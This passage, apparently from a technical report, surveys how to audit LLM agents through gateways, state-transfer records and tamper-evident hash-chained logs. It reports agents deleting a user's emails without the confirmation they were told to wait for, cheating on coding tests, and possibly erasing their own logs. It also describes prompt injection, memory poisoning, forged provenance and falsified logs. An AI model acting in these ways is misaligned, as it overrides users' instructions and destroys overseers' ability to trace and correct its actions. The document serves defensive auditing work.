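The code can be part of the scaffold or a separate gateway between the scaffold and the tools. Aegis, built by two members of the group behind *Auditable Agents* and a colleague, is one such gateway. When the model returns a tool call, Aegis extracts the text from its arguments, scans it for signs of risk and applies the operator's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human. Whatever the outcome, it records the tool, the full arguments, the time, the decision and any output. Its records are signed and hash-chained, but they don't cover the full chain of delegation behind a call.

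Nian and colleagues report that Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 consecutive calls, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds to 99% of them. A model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to answer, so users would hardly notice the delay. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

The delay is the most convincing of these results. The developers chose only 48 attacks, and these may not resemble what a determined attacker would try. Even if they were a random sample, blocking all 48 would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 6%. A false alarm rate of 1.2% would also have produced about 30 false alarms in one day from the 2,489 tool calls that Ash made on February 1.

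A log needs a record of which calls ran and what effect they had, separate from the gateway's decisions, because a call can be allowed and never run. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that saves each decision before returning it, while deliberately crashing, freezing and slowing its components. Out of 155,946 requests, 287 received no answer although the service had recorded a decision, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the client's two-second deadline. A client that acts only on timely answers would not have made those calls, but the service's log would still list some of them as allowed.

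Actions that bypass the gateway leave no record, which Bindschaedler and colleagues list as a basic limit of their recorder. For example, a gateway would not have recorded what Ash's background scripts did after they started.

### What current software records

There is little direct evidence of how well agent projects log their actions. Nian and colleagues rely on a scan in which *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) checked six open-source projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. The program reads source code and configuration files without running the agent, looking for problems such as exposed passwords, excessive privileges and unchecked model output reaching a tool. It produced 617 findings and rated 269 critical. Tools that accept unchecked input from the model accounted for 64%.

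These security findings provide little information about logs. A scaffold can accurately log a dangerous command, so Nian and colleagues' claim that a tool with unchecked inputs can't produce trustworthy records of its actions seems too strong. Their argument is more convincing when the command can change the log.

The count may also be inflated. Only 134 of the 617 findings were in the highest confidence tier. When the group scanned OpenClaw with a later version of the program, the scan returned 680 findings, and automatic sorting dismissed 615 of them as likely false positives. One finding that remained relevant was a skill with instructions for the agent to modify MEMORY.md, which an attacker could use to influence later sessions.

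#### OpenTelemetry

Defaults matter because many operators never change them. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for how programs report what they are doing. It describes each operation, such as one request to a model, as a "span" with named attributes. The April 2026 version of its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* required only the type of operation and the provider's name in every case. It required the requested model where available, and recommended the returned model name, the response ID, token counts and settings such as temperature.

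Software following the conventions records input messages, replies, system instructions and tool definitions only if somebody opts in, and the conventions warn that messages are likely to contain personal data. A default trace can therefore show that an agent sent 4,000 tokens to a particular model at 14:05 and received 180 back, but not the text. The list of attributes for a model call has no field for human approval, so these spans alone could not show whether the agent followed the email rule.

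A monitoring program may record "openai" as the provider when another company is running the model, because many services accept requests in OpenAI's format. The conventions suggest comparing the model names and the server address to check the provider.

All of this was still under development, as was OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. OpenTelemetry has since moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository. A builder who adopts them should store their version number with the log, because attribute names may change during a long deployment.

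#### OpenClaw's defaults

OpenClaw keeps several kinds of records besides the session transcript. According to OpenClaw's *Logging* in July 2026, the ordinary log files contain the provider, model, status and response time of each model call, but not the prompt or the reply. OpenClaw writes these files to a folder for temporary files by default, and deletes dated ones after 24 hours.

A separate "flight recorder" saves much more. According to OpenClaw's *Trajectory bundles*, it was on by default and recorded the compiled context, the submitted prompt, any switch to a fallback model and the end of each session. An exported bundle can also include the tool definitions, the OpenClaw version, a snapshot of the configuration and the active skills. This is a good part of what a log has to contain when the model is closed. However, approvals are not listed as a separate event type, so an auditor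 might have to look for them in the conversation.

The flight recorder also stores at most 10 mebibytes (about 10.5 million bytes) per session, after which new events replace the oldest. If every request included workspace files at the maximum length and the recorder stored them in full, an agent making 144 requests a day would fill the file in a little over a day. OpenClaw also truncates individual events above 256 kibibytes and deletes the recording when it removes the session. An operator can turn the recorder off with a single setting before starting the program.

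OpenClaw can export records to another system through an OpenTelemetry plugin, which operators must enable. By default, the export omits prompts, replies and the contents of tool calls. The September 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Privacy and trace context* describes a setting that adds them in shortened and redacted form. Even with that setting, the export omits system prompts, and it omits tool inputs and outputs when an external program such as Codex runs the tools. A sample configuration from OpenClaw keeps only one trace in five, which may be enough to notice that an agent has become slow but would probably miss a particular email that an auditor needs to find.

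These defaults suit a developer investigating a failure from the same day. To support an audit a month later, the operator would have to copy the flight recorder's files to longer-term storage before they roll over, and add a record of approvals.

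## Recording changes to the agent's memory and context

Suppose an operator asks an agent to suggest emails for deletion, but to delete nothing until told. When the conversation grows too long, the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary that omits the instruction to wait, and the agent then deletes ten emails. A log of tool calls will contain ten valid deletions, with the right times, arguments and replies from the mail server. An auditor can't tell from this log why the agent stopped waiting for permission, because no tool call removed the instruction.

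In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue that many failures of long-running agents start when the scaffold moves content from one place to another. Their model has four places: the context, the session history (the full transcript of a run), the memory, and the outside world of files, web pages and services. Eight kinds of state transfer connect them. A transfer can admit unchecked content, lose information while rewriting content, or restore an earlier state incompletely.

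At each transfer, the scaffold's own code writes a record and runs a check. Where possible, the check is a fixed rule, such as comparing two hashes, which takes almost no compute. Checks that depend on meaning, such as whether a summary still contains an instruction in different words, need a person or a second model. Using a second model requires another request and exposes that model to text an attacker may have written.

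| Transfer | What moves | How it fails | What to record | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Mail, web pages and tool results into the context | Hidden instructions arrive as data | Source, trust and sensitivity labels, hash, the tool call that fetched it | Fixed rule |
| Context assembly | Instruction files, tool descriptions and recalled memories into the context | An altered file or a bad memory takes effect | Hash of each item; why each memory was let in | Fixed rule |
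| Compaction | Older turns into a summary | The summary omits a constraint | Constraints and identifiers before and after; hash and location of the full transcript | Fixed rule for identifiers, second model for constraints |
| Memory write | Content from a session into memory | Planted or unverified content becomes permanent | Source passages, authority label, writer | Fixed rule for the source, second model for authority |
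| Consolidation | Several memories into one | A claim loses the limits on its use | Source entries, authority label, entries replaced | Fixed rule for the source, second model for authority |
| Action | Commands and messages to the outside world | A side effect nobody authorised | Tool, arguments and their origins, approval and how often the agent has used it | Fixed rule |
| Rollback | An earlier state back into every store | Part of the abandoned attempt survives | Identifiers of the restored copies and the server session; effects already final | Fixed rule |
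| Delegation | A task and part of the context to another agent | The second agent gets bad input or too much permission | Task, labels, permissions, result | Fixed rule |

All eight types of transfer use the same record format. Each record contains the type and time of the transfer; who acted and with what authorisation; the identifiers, hashes and labels of the content before and after; and the results of the checks. For actions and rollbacks, the record also links the saved copies of the files, transcript and memory to a session on the model's server.

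### Content entering the context

The label recording where an observation came from has to be written by the code that made the tool call. A web page can contain a line falsely attributed to the operator, and a check that trusts such attributions will accept it. Shah and Kathrotia cite Kekatos and colleagues, who replayed agent logs and found that one planted line defeated a naive provenance check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Tying each result to the call that produced it prevented this.

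Trust labels become less useful as trusted and untrusted content is mixed. If a summary of forty turns takes the lowest trust level of any turn, one web page makes the whole summary untrusted, and soon everything in the context has the same label. Summarising trusted and untrusted turns separately avoids this, as does tracking the source of each claim.

Context assembly then adds the instruction files and recalled memories. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study by Yan in which between 84% and 96% of the security rules in such files had no matching control in the scaffold. They therefore recommend recording, next to each file's hash, which of its rules have a matching control.

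### Instruction files that the agent edits

Since the agent can rewrite AGENTS.md, every context-assembly record should contain a hash of each instruction file. Comparing the hashes shows whether a file changed and between which requests. To find out what changed and who changed it, the builder also needs the text of each version, stored under its hash, and the record of the write that produced it.

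A fixed rule can then sort the changes by origin. If the new hash matches the output of a recorded write, the agent made the edit through a tool, and the source passages recorded with that write show what the agent had been reading. If no write matches, the edit was made by a route the scaffold doesn't record, as may have happened with Ash's wiped memory files. In that case, a hash taken at the start of the next session would have shown whether the attacker's version was still being loaded.

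The scaffold should hash both the file on disk and the text it inserts into the context, because OpenClaw truncates long files. Neither hash would have revealed the changes to the web page linked from Ash's memory file, so the observation records also have to cover each web fetch.

### What compaction loses

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based the email example in *Lost in Context Compaction* on a real incident. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, told an OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting her inbox anyway. In the staged version, an agent running the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b deleted no emails before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction and a prompt such as "continue", it deleted emails without permission in 30 of those sessions.

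The summary had dropped the constraint in 28 of the 30 sessions with a deletion. But it had also dropped the constraint in 75 of the 100 sessions overall, so most sessions that lost it had no deletion. Repeating the constraint in the first message after compaction still left 13 violations. An auditor therefore can't infer a violation from a lost constraint, or compliance from a surviving one, and needs both the compaction record and the action record.

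For the wider measurement, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different constraints into long conversations of three kinds: ordinary chat, tool use and web research. The compactors, most of which were open-weight models prompted to summarise, kept 17% of the constraints on average. The one closed model, GPT-5.4-mini, kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the case. The conditions were hard because in the main test the constraint appeared only once, at the start, and many of the conversations were shorter ones joined together. The compactors kept somewhat more of the constraints that already existed in real GitHub issues, but none kept more than 28.6%.

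Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested larger closed models on long programming tasks. The first message set three rules against cheating: no copying of the original program, no internet access, and an original implementation. On average, the first summary lacked about one of these rules and the tenth about two, although the summarising prompt asked the model to include constraints that should persist. Each summary builds on the last, so a lost rule rarely comes back. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked an average of 0.51 rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

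Results from real sessions looked better. In 44 coding sessions between people and agents, Salle and colleagues used a model to find 269 constraints from users, and the next summary kept 81% of them, or about 75% with a different model as judge. The average was this high partly because many of the constraints described what to build, and summaries lost only 6.2% of those. They lost 35.9% of instructions on how to work and 36.8% of instructions on what to leave alone. If every later compaction lost the same share, about a quarter of the instructions on what to leave alone would remain after three compactions.

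An operator who judges the agent by its results is unlikely to notice that it has lost rules in compaction. The task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed with the number of compactions, since an agent can reread its files to find out what it was building. Lost rules don't explain all the misconduct, because cheating in the programming tests began before the first compaction.

Keeping a separate list of constraints helps with both prevention and auditing. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, list each constraint, and append the list to every summary. The list retained more than 90% of the constraints, and the agent complied in 93% to 96% of test questions. The compaction record can also include a comparison of the summary against this list. A fixed rule can detect a missing file name or account number, and a second model can judge paraphrased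 constraints. Shah and Kathrotia propose building the list before any untrusted content enters the context, so that a hostile page cannot add to it, and logging the second model's prompt and answer.

### Compaction on the provider's servers

A fixed rule or a second model can check what a summary left out only if the builder can read the summary. OpenAI offers compaction on its own servers, but it returns an encrypted item that it describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The builder can log this item and its hash but can't check what was lost.

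The user's words may survive outside the encrypted item. In a sample reply from OpenAI, the user's message appears in plain text beside it. A post in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID* quotes older documentation as saying that all user messages would be kept word for word. The current guide says only that the result can include items from the earlier conversation, so a builder should check each result for the constraints the agent must follow and resend any that are missing.

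Anthropic gives the builder more control. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, Claude writes the summary on the server, but the builder can supply the summarising prompt, keep recent turns word for word, or run their own summariser. Anthropic's *Compaction* explains that in threshold mode, the service ignores everything before the summary in later requests, even if the scaffold still sends it. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a related feature that clears old tool results before the prompt reaches Claude. With either feature on, an exact copy of the request the builder sent contains text the model never received, so the log needs to include these settings alongside the request.

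A builder who wants to audit compaction should run it in the scaffold, which can require choosing that option explicitly. Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), supports compaction by either the scaffold or the provider, but its automatic mode tries the provider's version first, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*.

### Memory writes

In memory poisoning, an attacker gets false content or instructions into an agent's memory, and the scaffold keeps loading them in later sessions, even after the original email or page is gone. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways that content gets written: the agent follows a direct instruction to remember something, it applies a standing policy to save whatever seems useful, compaction stores a summary, or, in some agents, a completed task is turned into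 a reusable skill. In tests on OpenClaw and Nous Research's Hermes, about half of the attacks succeeded on average. Such systems typically don't check what the model decides to write before storing it.

Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, measured how often agents stored a planted rule in memory and how often they acted on a stored rule in a new session. The rates were 73.7% and 55.5% on OpenClaw, and 66.9% and 81.7% on Claude Code. All the agents ran on DeepSeek or Qwen models, so the Claude Code figures measure Anthropic's scaffold and not its models. A warning in the prompt made agents store the rule less often in many settings, but gave little protection once the rule was in memory.

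The best time to check a memory entry is when the agent writes it. If each entry includes references to the passages it came from, a fixed rule can hold back any entry that relies on an untrusted page until the operator approves it. Checking whether an entry is true is harder. A coding agent can run a test, though passing it doesn't make the source trustworthy, and an agent that reads mail has no equivalent test.

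### Consolidation

Many scaffolds periodically merge and rewrite what the agent has saved. The entry "The user lives in Seattle" might come from the user, or from a stranger's email that the user never confirmed. The agent may update the user's profile if the user said it, but should ask first if it came from the email. If the rewrite keeps the claim but drops its source, the entry is the same in both cases. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this "authority collapse" in *When Memory Becomes Authority*.

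The researchers wrote 350 pairs of histories in which the claim and the later task were the same but the source differed, and ran them through seven memory consolidation designs on each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one unauthorised claim gained authority it should not have had. This happened in 17.8% of cases on average and 44.3% at most. The remaining combination stored none of the 350 unauthorised claims, so none could gain authority.

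Elsewhere, too, the systems lowered the average by discarding 74% of the unauthorised claims. When Zhan and colleagues told one design to keep the claim in question, the rate rose from 21.6% to 55.8%. When they told it to preserve the speaker's identity and any uncertainty as well, the rate fell to 9.9%.

Losing an entry's source affects what the agent does. When an entry had no source, seven models took the same action in 50.3% of cases where it was forbidden and 49.4% of cases where it was permitted, so they barely distinguished between the two. Stating the source in the entry's text reduced the rate of forbidden actions to 40.5%. Keeping the original wording but attaching a separate authority label as structured data reduced it to 5.8%.

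In a test of the full process, a model picked the message that supported each entry, and a fixed rule turned the sender's role into a label. Forbidden actions fell from 59 in 350 to none, while the agent completed 140 permitted tasks instead of 139. The true rate of forbidden actions could still be almost 1%, and the test covered only one combination of models under one simple policy. But the label takes little work to produce, so it is worth storing for the audit even if it doesn't prevent forbidden actions.

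Ordinary programming errors can also strip labels. *How Much Should an Agent Remember* (2026) reports that an earlier version of its software rebuilt each merged entry from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped the rest, including a tag that another team relied on. The developers now run a test that compares the total supporting evidence before and after each merge. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that later stages cannot recover provenance discarded during consolidation.

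The simplest protection against a bad merge is to keep the original memory entries. *MEMOIR* (2026) archives them so that a merge can be undone, and accepts a merge only if it passes a second model's checks and meets fixed limits on length and coverage. *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (2026) consolidates memories by fixed rules, without using a model. After each run, it logs the version of the rules and the range of events it processed, so a reviewer can trace an entry back to its evidence.

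### Actions and delegation

An action record should include the tool, its arguments, and the source of each argument, because a payment request looks the same whether the account number came from the operator's message or a web page.

The log should also count how many times the agent has used each approval. If a payment request times out and the scaffold tries again, it may issue a new single-use token for the same approval, and the agent could then pay the bill twice. The count has to be stored outside the conversation, because a rollback would otherwise erase it. A fixed rule can then block the second use.

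When an agent delegates a task to another agent, the record includes the task, the content passed on and the permissions granted. A fixed rule checks that the second agent received no permission the first one lacked. The second agent's result comes back with a label, like any other observation.

### Rollback and hidden server state

To undo an abandoned attempt, the scaffold has to restore the files, the transcript and the memory. The model's server may also hold data from the attempt, because servers often keep a key-value cache of intermediate results for text the model has already processed, which makes the next request faster. If a session keeps using that cache after the scaffold has deleted some turns, the model still works from the deleted text.

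Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, isolated this effect in seven families of open-weight models. An agent had to send a confidential report to an approved recipient. In a branch that the application later rejected, a document, a tool result or a user message named a different recipient, in wording that ranged from neutral to commanding. The researchers sent the same final request twice, once with the old cache and once with a cache rebuilt from the cleaned transcript. The report went to the wrong recipient in 25 of 63 cases with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt one. None of the final requests contained the wrong name, so a log of their text would have shown nothing wrong.

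The 25 cases came from four of the models. Two of them failed every time, one failed in six of nine cases, and one failed once. The other three models were unaffected. The effect also appeared when LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, performed the rollback correctly, because LangGraph restores the transcript but has no control over the server's cache.

The danger exists only in sessions that carry a cache forward. Common server software such as vLLM reuses cached results only for text in the new request, so this reuse cannot bring back deleted turns. Zhang and Yang did not test commercial providers and list those providers' hidden caches as "UNKNOWN".

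A builder on a closed endpoint can't inspect the cache but can avoid depending on it. After a rollback, the scaffold should send the whole cleaned transcript as a new request, without a reference to the earlier session. OpenAI lets a scaffold send only the new message and the identifier of the previous response, but if that response belongs to the abandoned branch, the branch's content returns to the agent's context. An encrypted compaction item from the branch can also bring that content back, so the scaffold should return to a point before the item. As an extra precaution, Shah and Kathrotia suggest changing the opening line so that the server can't match old cached text, though it must then process everything again. The rollback record should state that the server's state was hidden, because the builder can't confirm that the provider discarded it.

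### One failure in five steps

Shah and Kathrotia describe a chain that runs through several transfers. For example, suppose the operator has told the agent never to pay a new account without asking.

1. The agent reads a web page on which an attacker has hidden an instruction about a supplier's "new" bank account. The observation record labels the page untrusted and stores its hash.
2. The page is so long that it triggers compaction, and the summary drops the operator's rule. The compaction record lists the rule before and marks it missing after.
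3. The agent saves the account number to memory. The write record links the entry to the page.
4. In a later session, the scaffold loads the entry and the agent pays the account. The context-assembly record lists the entry, and the action record links the payment to it and names the permission used.
5. The scaffold rolls back the workspace, but the server session keeps its cache. The rollback record shows restored files with no new cache identifier, or, on a closed endpoint, a flag that the cache was hidden.

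The auditor starts from the payment and follows the links back to the memory entry and then to the page. The compaction record shows that the missing rule existed only in the first conversation, so it never reached the second. A tool log would contain the page request, perhaps an edit to a memory file, and the payment days later, but nothing connecting them. The records can't recover the money, but the operator can see from the rollback record that they should not continue in the same server session.

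### A test on 240 runs

Shah and Kathrotia implemented all eight records in Python and tested them on 240 controlled runs. Half of the runs were harmless, and the rest contained six kinds of planted fault, with 20 runs of each: hidden instructions with a forged source, constraints lost in compaction, authority collapse, reuse of an approval after a rollback, a rollback that left the server's cache in place, and a second agent with excessive permissions or tainted input. They compared their records with OpenTelemetry spans and a plain log of tool calls.

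| Log | Faults detected (recall) | False alarms on harmless runs | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, fixed rules only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The OpenTelemetry spans lacked lasting records of approvals, so many approved actions looked like violations. Used alone, the fixed rules missed only paraphrased constraints, and the second model caught most of those.

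Removing groups of fields reduced how often the records identified the faulty step. The rate fell from 98.3% to 48.3% without the links between content before and after each transfer, to 65.0% without the authorisation and cache fields, and to 83.3% without the before-and-after comparisons for rewrites. Shah and Kathrotia did not report how these removals affected recall.

The two authors built both the faults and the records that catch them, which limits what the percentages mean. The full records identified the step in 118 of the 120 faulty runs. Removing each of the three groups of fields lowered that count by 60, 40 and 18, which also add up to 118, as one would expect if each planted fault left its trace in exactly one group. Real failures may not follow this pattern, and some will leave no trace in any field that the designers thought of. The test shows that a log without these fields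 misses faults that appear only there. It can't predict what share of real failures a builder would catch, especially as the runs did not involve live production work.

The storage and timing figures depend less on the choice of faults. A record averaged 524 bytes. Seven of the eight transfers took a median of 12 to 22 microseconds to record and check by fixed rules, and the eighth, compaction, took 82 microseconds. Records of a thousand transfers would take up about half a megabyte. The full text they point to would need additional storage, and any requests to a second model would add to the cost.

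## Protecting the log against alteration and omission

The records described so far help an auditor only if they still contain what the scaffold wrote. Four parties could alter or delete them. The agent could do so without bad intent. Ash could run any shell command on its machine, and an agent with that access might delete its own log to free disk space or to follow an instruction hidden in an email. An intruder who takes over the machine has the same access and a stronger motive. The operator owns the disk and, in a dispute, may want to remove the record of an approval. The builder writes the recording code and, if it sells the agent as a service, often runs the agent too, so a customer with a complaint against the builder has to get the log from the builder.

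Nian and colleagues rate a log's protection on a scale from 0 to 3, where the two middle levels are append-only and hash-chained. The scale does not cover where the log and its keys are stored. A signed log whose key is on the agent's own machine can be less secure against an intruder than an unsigned log on a server the agent cannot reach.

### Append-only storage

Append-only storage accepts new records but does not allow old ones to be changed or deleted. This protects the log from an agent or a faulty script with ordinary access. But if the rule is only a file setting on the agent's machine, anyone with administrator rights can switch it off.

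Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) points out that cryptography can reveal a deletion but cannot prevent one. Preventing deletion requires a medium that nobody can erase, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. The paper mentions that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

Cloud storage now offers something similar. Quarry Systems' *Audit & guarantee tiers* describes a lock on Amazon's S3 storage that prevents anyone, even the account's root user, from overwriting or deleting an object until a set period ends. Quarry's default period is 3,650 days. The lock doesn't protect a record from being altered before it reaches storage. An operator who locks whole records for ten years may also be unable to erase personal data in them, which is a reason to lock only their hashes.

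### Hash chains

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if the data change. In a hash chain, each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ∥ e_i)

Here e_i is the i-th record, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, ∥ again joins the two parts end to end, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. The scaffold has to write every record in one exact format, because reordering the fields would change the hash.

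Suppose a log has four records: the agent reads a supplier's email, the approval field for its reply is "none", the agent sends the reply, and the mail server accepts it. Someone later replaces "none" in record 2 with the operator's user ID. To check for changes, the auditor recomputes each hash from its record and the previous stored hash, then compares the last hash and the number of records with a copy kept elsewhere.

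| What the falsifier does | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 | Record 4 | Outside copy of h_4 and the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes record 2 only | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes | Matches |
| Changes record 2 and its hash | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Matches |
| Changes record 2 and recomputes h_2, h_3 and h_4 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Differs |
| Deletes record 4 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Missing | Differs |

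The chain catches an edit only if the editor doesn't recompute the hashes. Recomputing three hashes takes almost no time and requires no secret, so anyone who can write to the file can do it. Deleting the newest records is even easier. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening genetic designs that includes an audit log, states that "every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain", so without the outside copy, a shortened log looks like a complete log of fewer events.

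### Signatures

The recorder signs a record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Someone who recomputes the chain without the private key can't produce valid signatures for the new hashes. But an intruder who finds the key on the machine can sign a rewritten log, and so can an operator who holds it legitimately.

Schneier and Kelsey's scheme limits what an intruder gains from the key. The logging machine shares a starting key A_0 with a trusted machine elsewhere and uses the current key to compute an authentication code for each record. After record j, it replaces the key with

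A_{j+1} = H(A_j)

and destroys the old one. (The full formula also hashes a fixed label.) An intruder who arrives after record 500 finds the key for record 501 and can forge everything from there on. Since nobody can run a hash function backwards, the intruder can't forge records 1 to 500. They can still delete those records, but the trusted machine will notice at the next contact. An operator who kept a copy of A_0 from the start could rewrite everything, so the scheme is a defence against the intruder and the agent, not against a dishonest operator.

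### Merkle trees

To check a chain, an auditor needs every record up to the one in question. If the log covers a year and the dispute concerns one email, the auditor has to process many unrelated records and may see other people's mail. A Merkle tree avoids both problems. The recorder hashes each record in a batch, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash, the root, remains.

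For a batch of 100 records, the levels of the tree contain 100, 50, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1 hashes, with the last hash duplicated wherever the number is odd. The auditor hashes the disputed record, then repeatedly joins the result to its neighbouring hash and hashes the pair. After seven of these steps, the result should match the root. The operator must supply the seven neighbouring hashes, which at 32 bytes each total 224 bytes. The proof for one of n records takes log₂ n hashes, rounded up, so the proof for one of a million records takes 20.

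Bindschaedler and colleagues link the batches in their recorder, the Agent Flight Recorder, which uses the eight-field format. If M_t is the Merkle root of batch t (they call a batch an epoch), the epoch root is

R_t = H(M_t ∥ R_{t−1})

and for the first batch R_0 = H(M_0 ∥ 0³²), where 0³² stands for 32 zero bytes. If somebody removes a whole batch, the next epoch root no longer matches the one before it. The tree can't stop an operator from keeping two complete logs, each consistent in itself, and showing a different one to each auditor. This is called a fork.

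### Anchoring outside the operator's control

Anchoring means storing the log's latest hash where anyone likely to falsify the log cannot change it. If the log no longer matches that hash, an auditor knows that somebody rewrote, shortened or forked the log. Where the hash is stored matters more than the cryptography. Quarry's documentation warns that anyone who can rewrite the log can also change a root hash stored beside it to match.

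*Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source Python package of the same name, by Brian Kuan, that writes each tool call, model call, data access and approval as one line in a hash-chained file. An outside witness periodically stores the record count and the latest hash. If the operator later deletes records that the witness had already counted and recomputes the chain, the file is internally consistent but no longer matches what the witness stored. A witness that the operator runs gives a customer no assurance. Kuan plans to fund the project by hosting a witness service.

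Records newer than the last anchor are still unprotected. Bindschaedler and colleagues assume one event per second, so a batch of 100 leaves records unprotected for up to 100 seconds. A persistent agent that makes two tool calls in each half-hourly check would take just over a day to fill the same batch. A builder of such an agent should anchor on a timer and raise an alarm if an anchor is late, because an operator can also delay one on purpose.

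### How the Agent Flight Recorder performed

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their recorder on synthetic logs of up to 10,000 events, adding one layer of protection at a time. The structured format alone took a median of 6 microseconds and 476 bytes per event, compared with 48 microseconds and 512 bytes for the complete system. The hash chain accounts for most of the added time. Linking and anchoring batches barely changed the median, but the event that closed each batch took about 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to prepare and sign a blockchain transaction, which can be done in the background.

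To test for tampering, the researchers attacked a log at ten positions, including the last two.

| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle batches | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder records | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed edits to the final record and its deletion because this design stores each record's hash in the next record. There were no false alarms. The perfect scores show that the software works as the mathematics predicts, but not how it would perform against a skilled attacker. The simulated tampering evidently didn't include recomputing the later hashes, since a chain alone would then have caught nothing. The researchers add that detecting a shortened log after a break-in requires a copy on another machine.

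The test on real data replayed just 38 events from five sessions of SWE-agent, a research coding agent. It measured only the overhead relative to plain logging, a median of about 14 microseconds.

Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum, or $2.30 on a layer-2 network, a cheaper blockchain that settles its transactions on Ethereum. The researchers measured the computation on a test network and assumed the fees, so the dollar figures will change with prices. At the layer-2 rate, anchoring once an hour would cost about $20 a year.

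### Which kind of anchor is enough

| Where the hash goes | What the auditor has to trust | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | The storage company | Internal audits, where the threat is the agent or an intruder |
| Timestamping authority, which signs a hash together with the time | The authority's key and clock | The parties have agreed on an authority and need to know that a log existed by a certain date |
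| Transparency log, a public append-only Merkle tree | The log's operator, and any independent witnesses who sign its roots | The parties have agreed on a log and need to rule out two versions |
| Public blockchain | That the network keeps running and its history stays fixed | The parties have not agreed on any intermediary |

Bindschaedler and colleagues make much the same recommendations. They consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and think a timestamping authority or a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain for two companies that have already chosen an auditor. They built only the blockchain version, so their comparison of these options rests on argument, not testing.

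A timestamp alone does not prevent a fork, because an operator can have two versions of the log stamped and later present one of them. Transparency logs address this. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, require an untrusted logger to prove both that a given event is still in the log and that today's log is consistent with the one auditors saw earlier.

Even with a blockchain, the auditor must know in advance which account belongs to the recorder, and somebody has to keep the actual records. Kuan told Zorz that after an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and took roughly 17,600 actions over five days, the company could retrieve only some of the agent's logs.

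For one person running an OpenClaw agent, write-once storage in an account whose password the agent doesn't have is probably enough. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents' permissions, keeps the whole hash chain on a different machine from the agent and lets operators copy its latest hash to locked storage or a transparency log. A blockchain is worth considering when, for example, one company's agent has delegated a task to another company's agent and the companies blame each other for the result.

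### An unaltered log can still be incomplete or false

All these methods show that entries have not changed since the recorder protected them. They don't show that the recorder captured every action or that the entries were true when written. Schneier and Kelsey point out that once an attacker controls the logging machine, the machine will write whatever the attacker wants, and no security measure can protect those entries.

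Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, demonstrated the problem with aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to its log and made the scaffold write a false log as it ran. In 14 runs the scaffold left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain still verified in all 28 runs.

The same gap can appear when nobody has altered the log. When a model sends several tool calls in one reply, an unmodified SWE-agent rejects the reply, requests a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs on GPT-5.5, SWE-agent omitted tool calls that the model had made, for this reason or a similar one. Across five scaffolds, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

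Careful reading does not reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. When Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, judging by majority vote in groups of three, caught 37% of the altered copies. The researchers had refined the alterations until a strong model could not pick them out even beside the original, so cruder forgeries would be easier to spot.

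Records can also be lost in a crash. Shaw set a database to confirm each write before it had reached the disk, then crashed it in five runs. The log lost the records of seven decisions that clients had already received, but every chain still passed verification because the loss only made it shorter.

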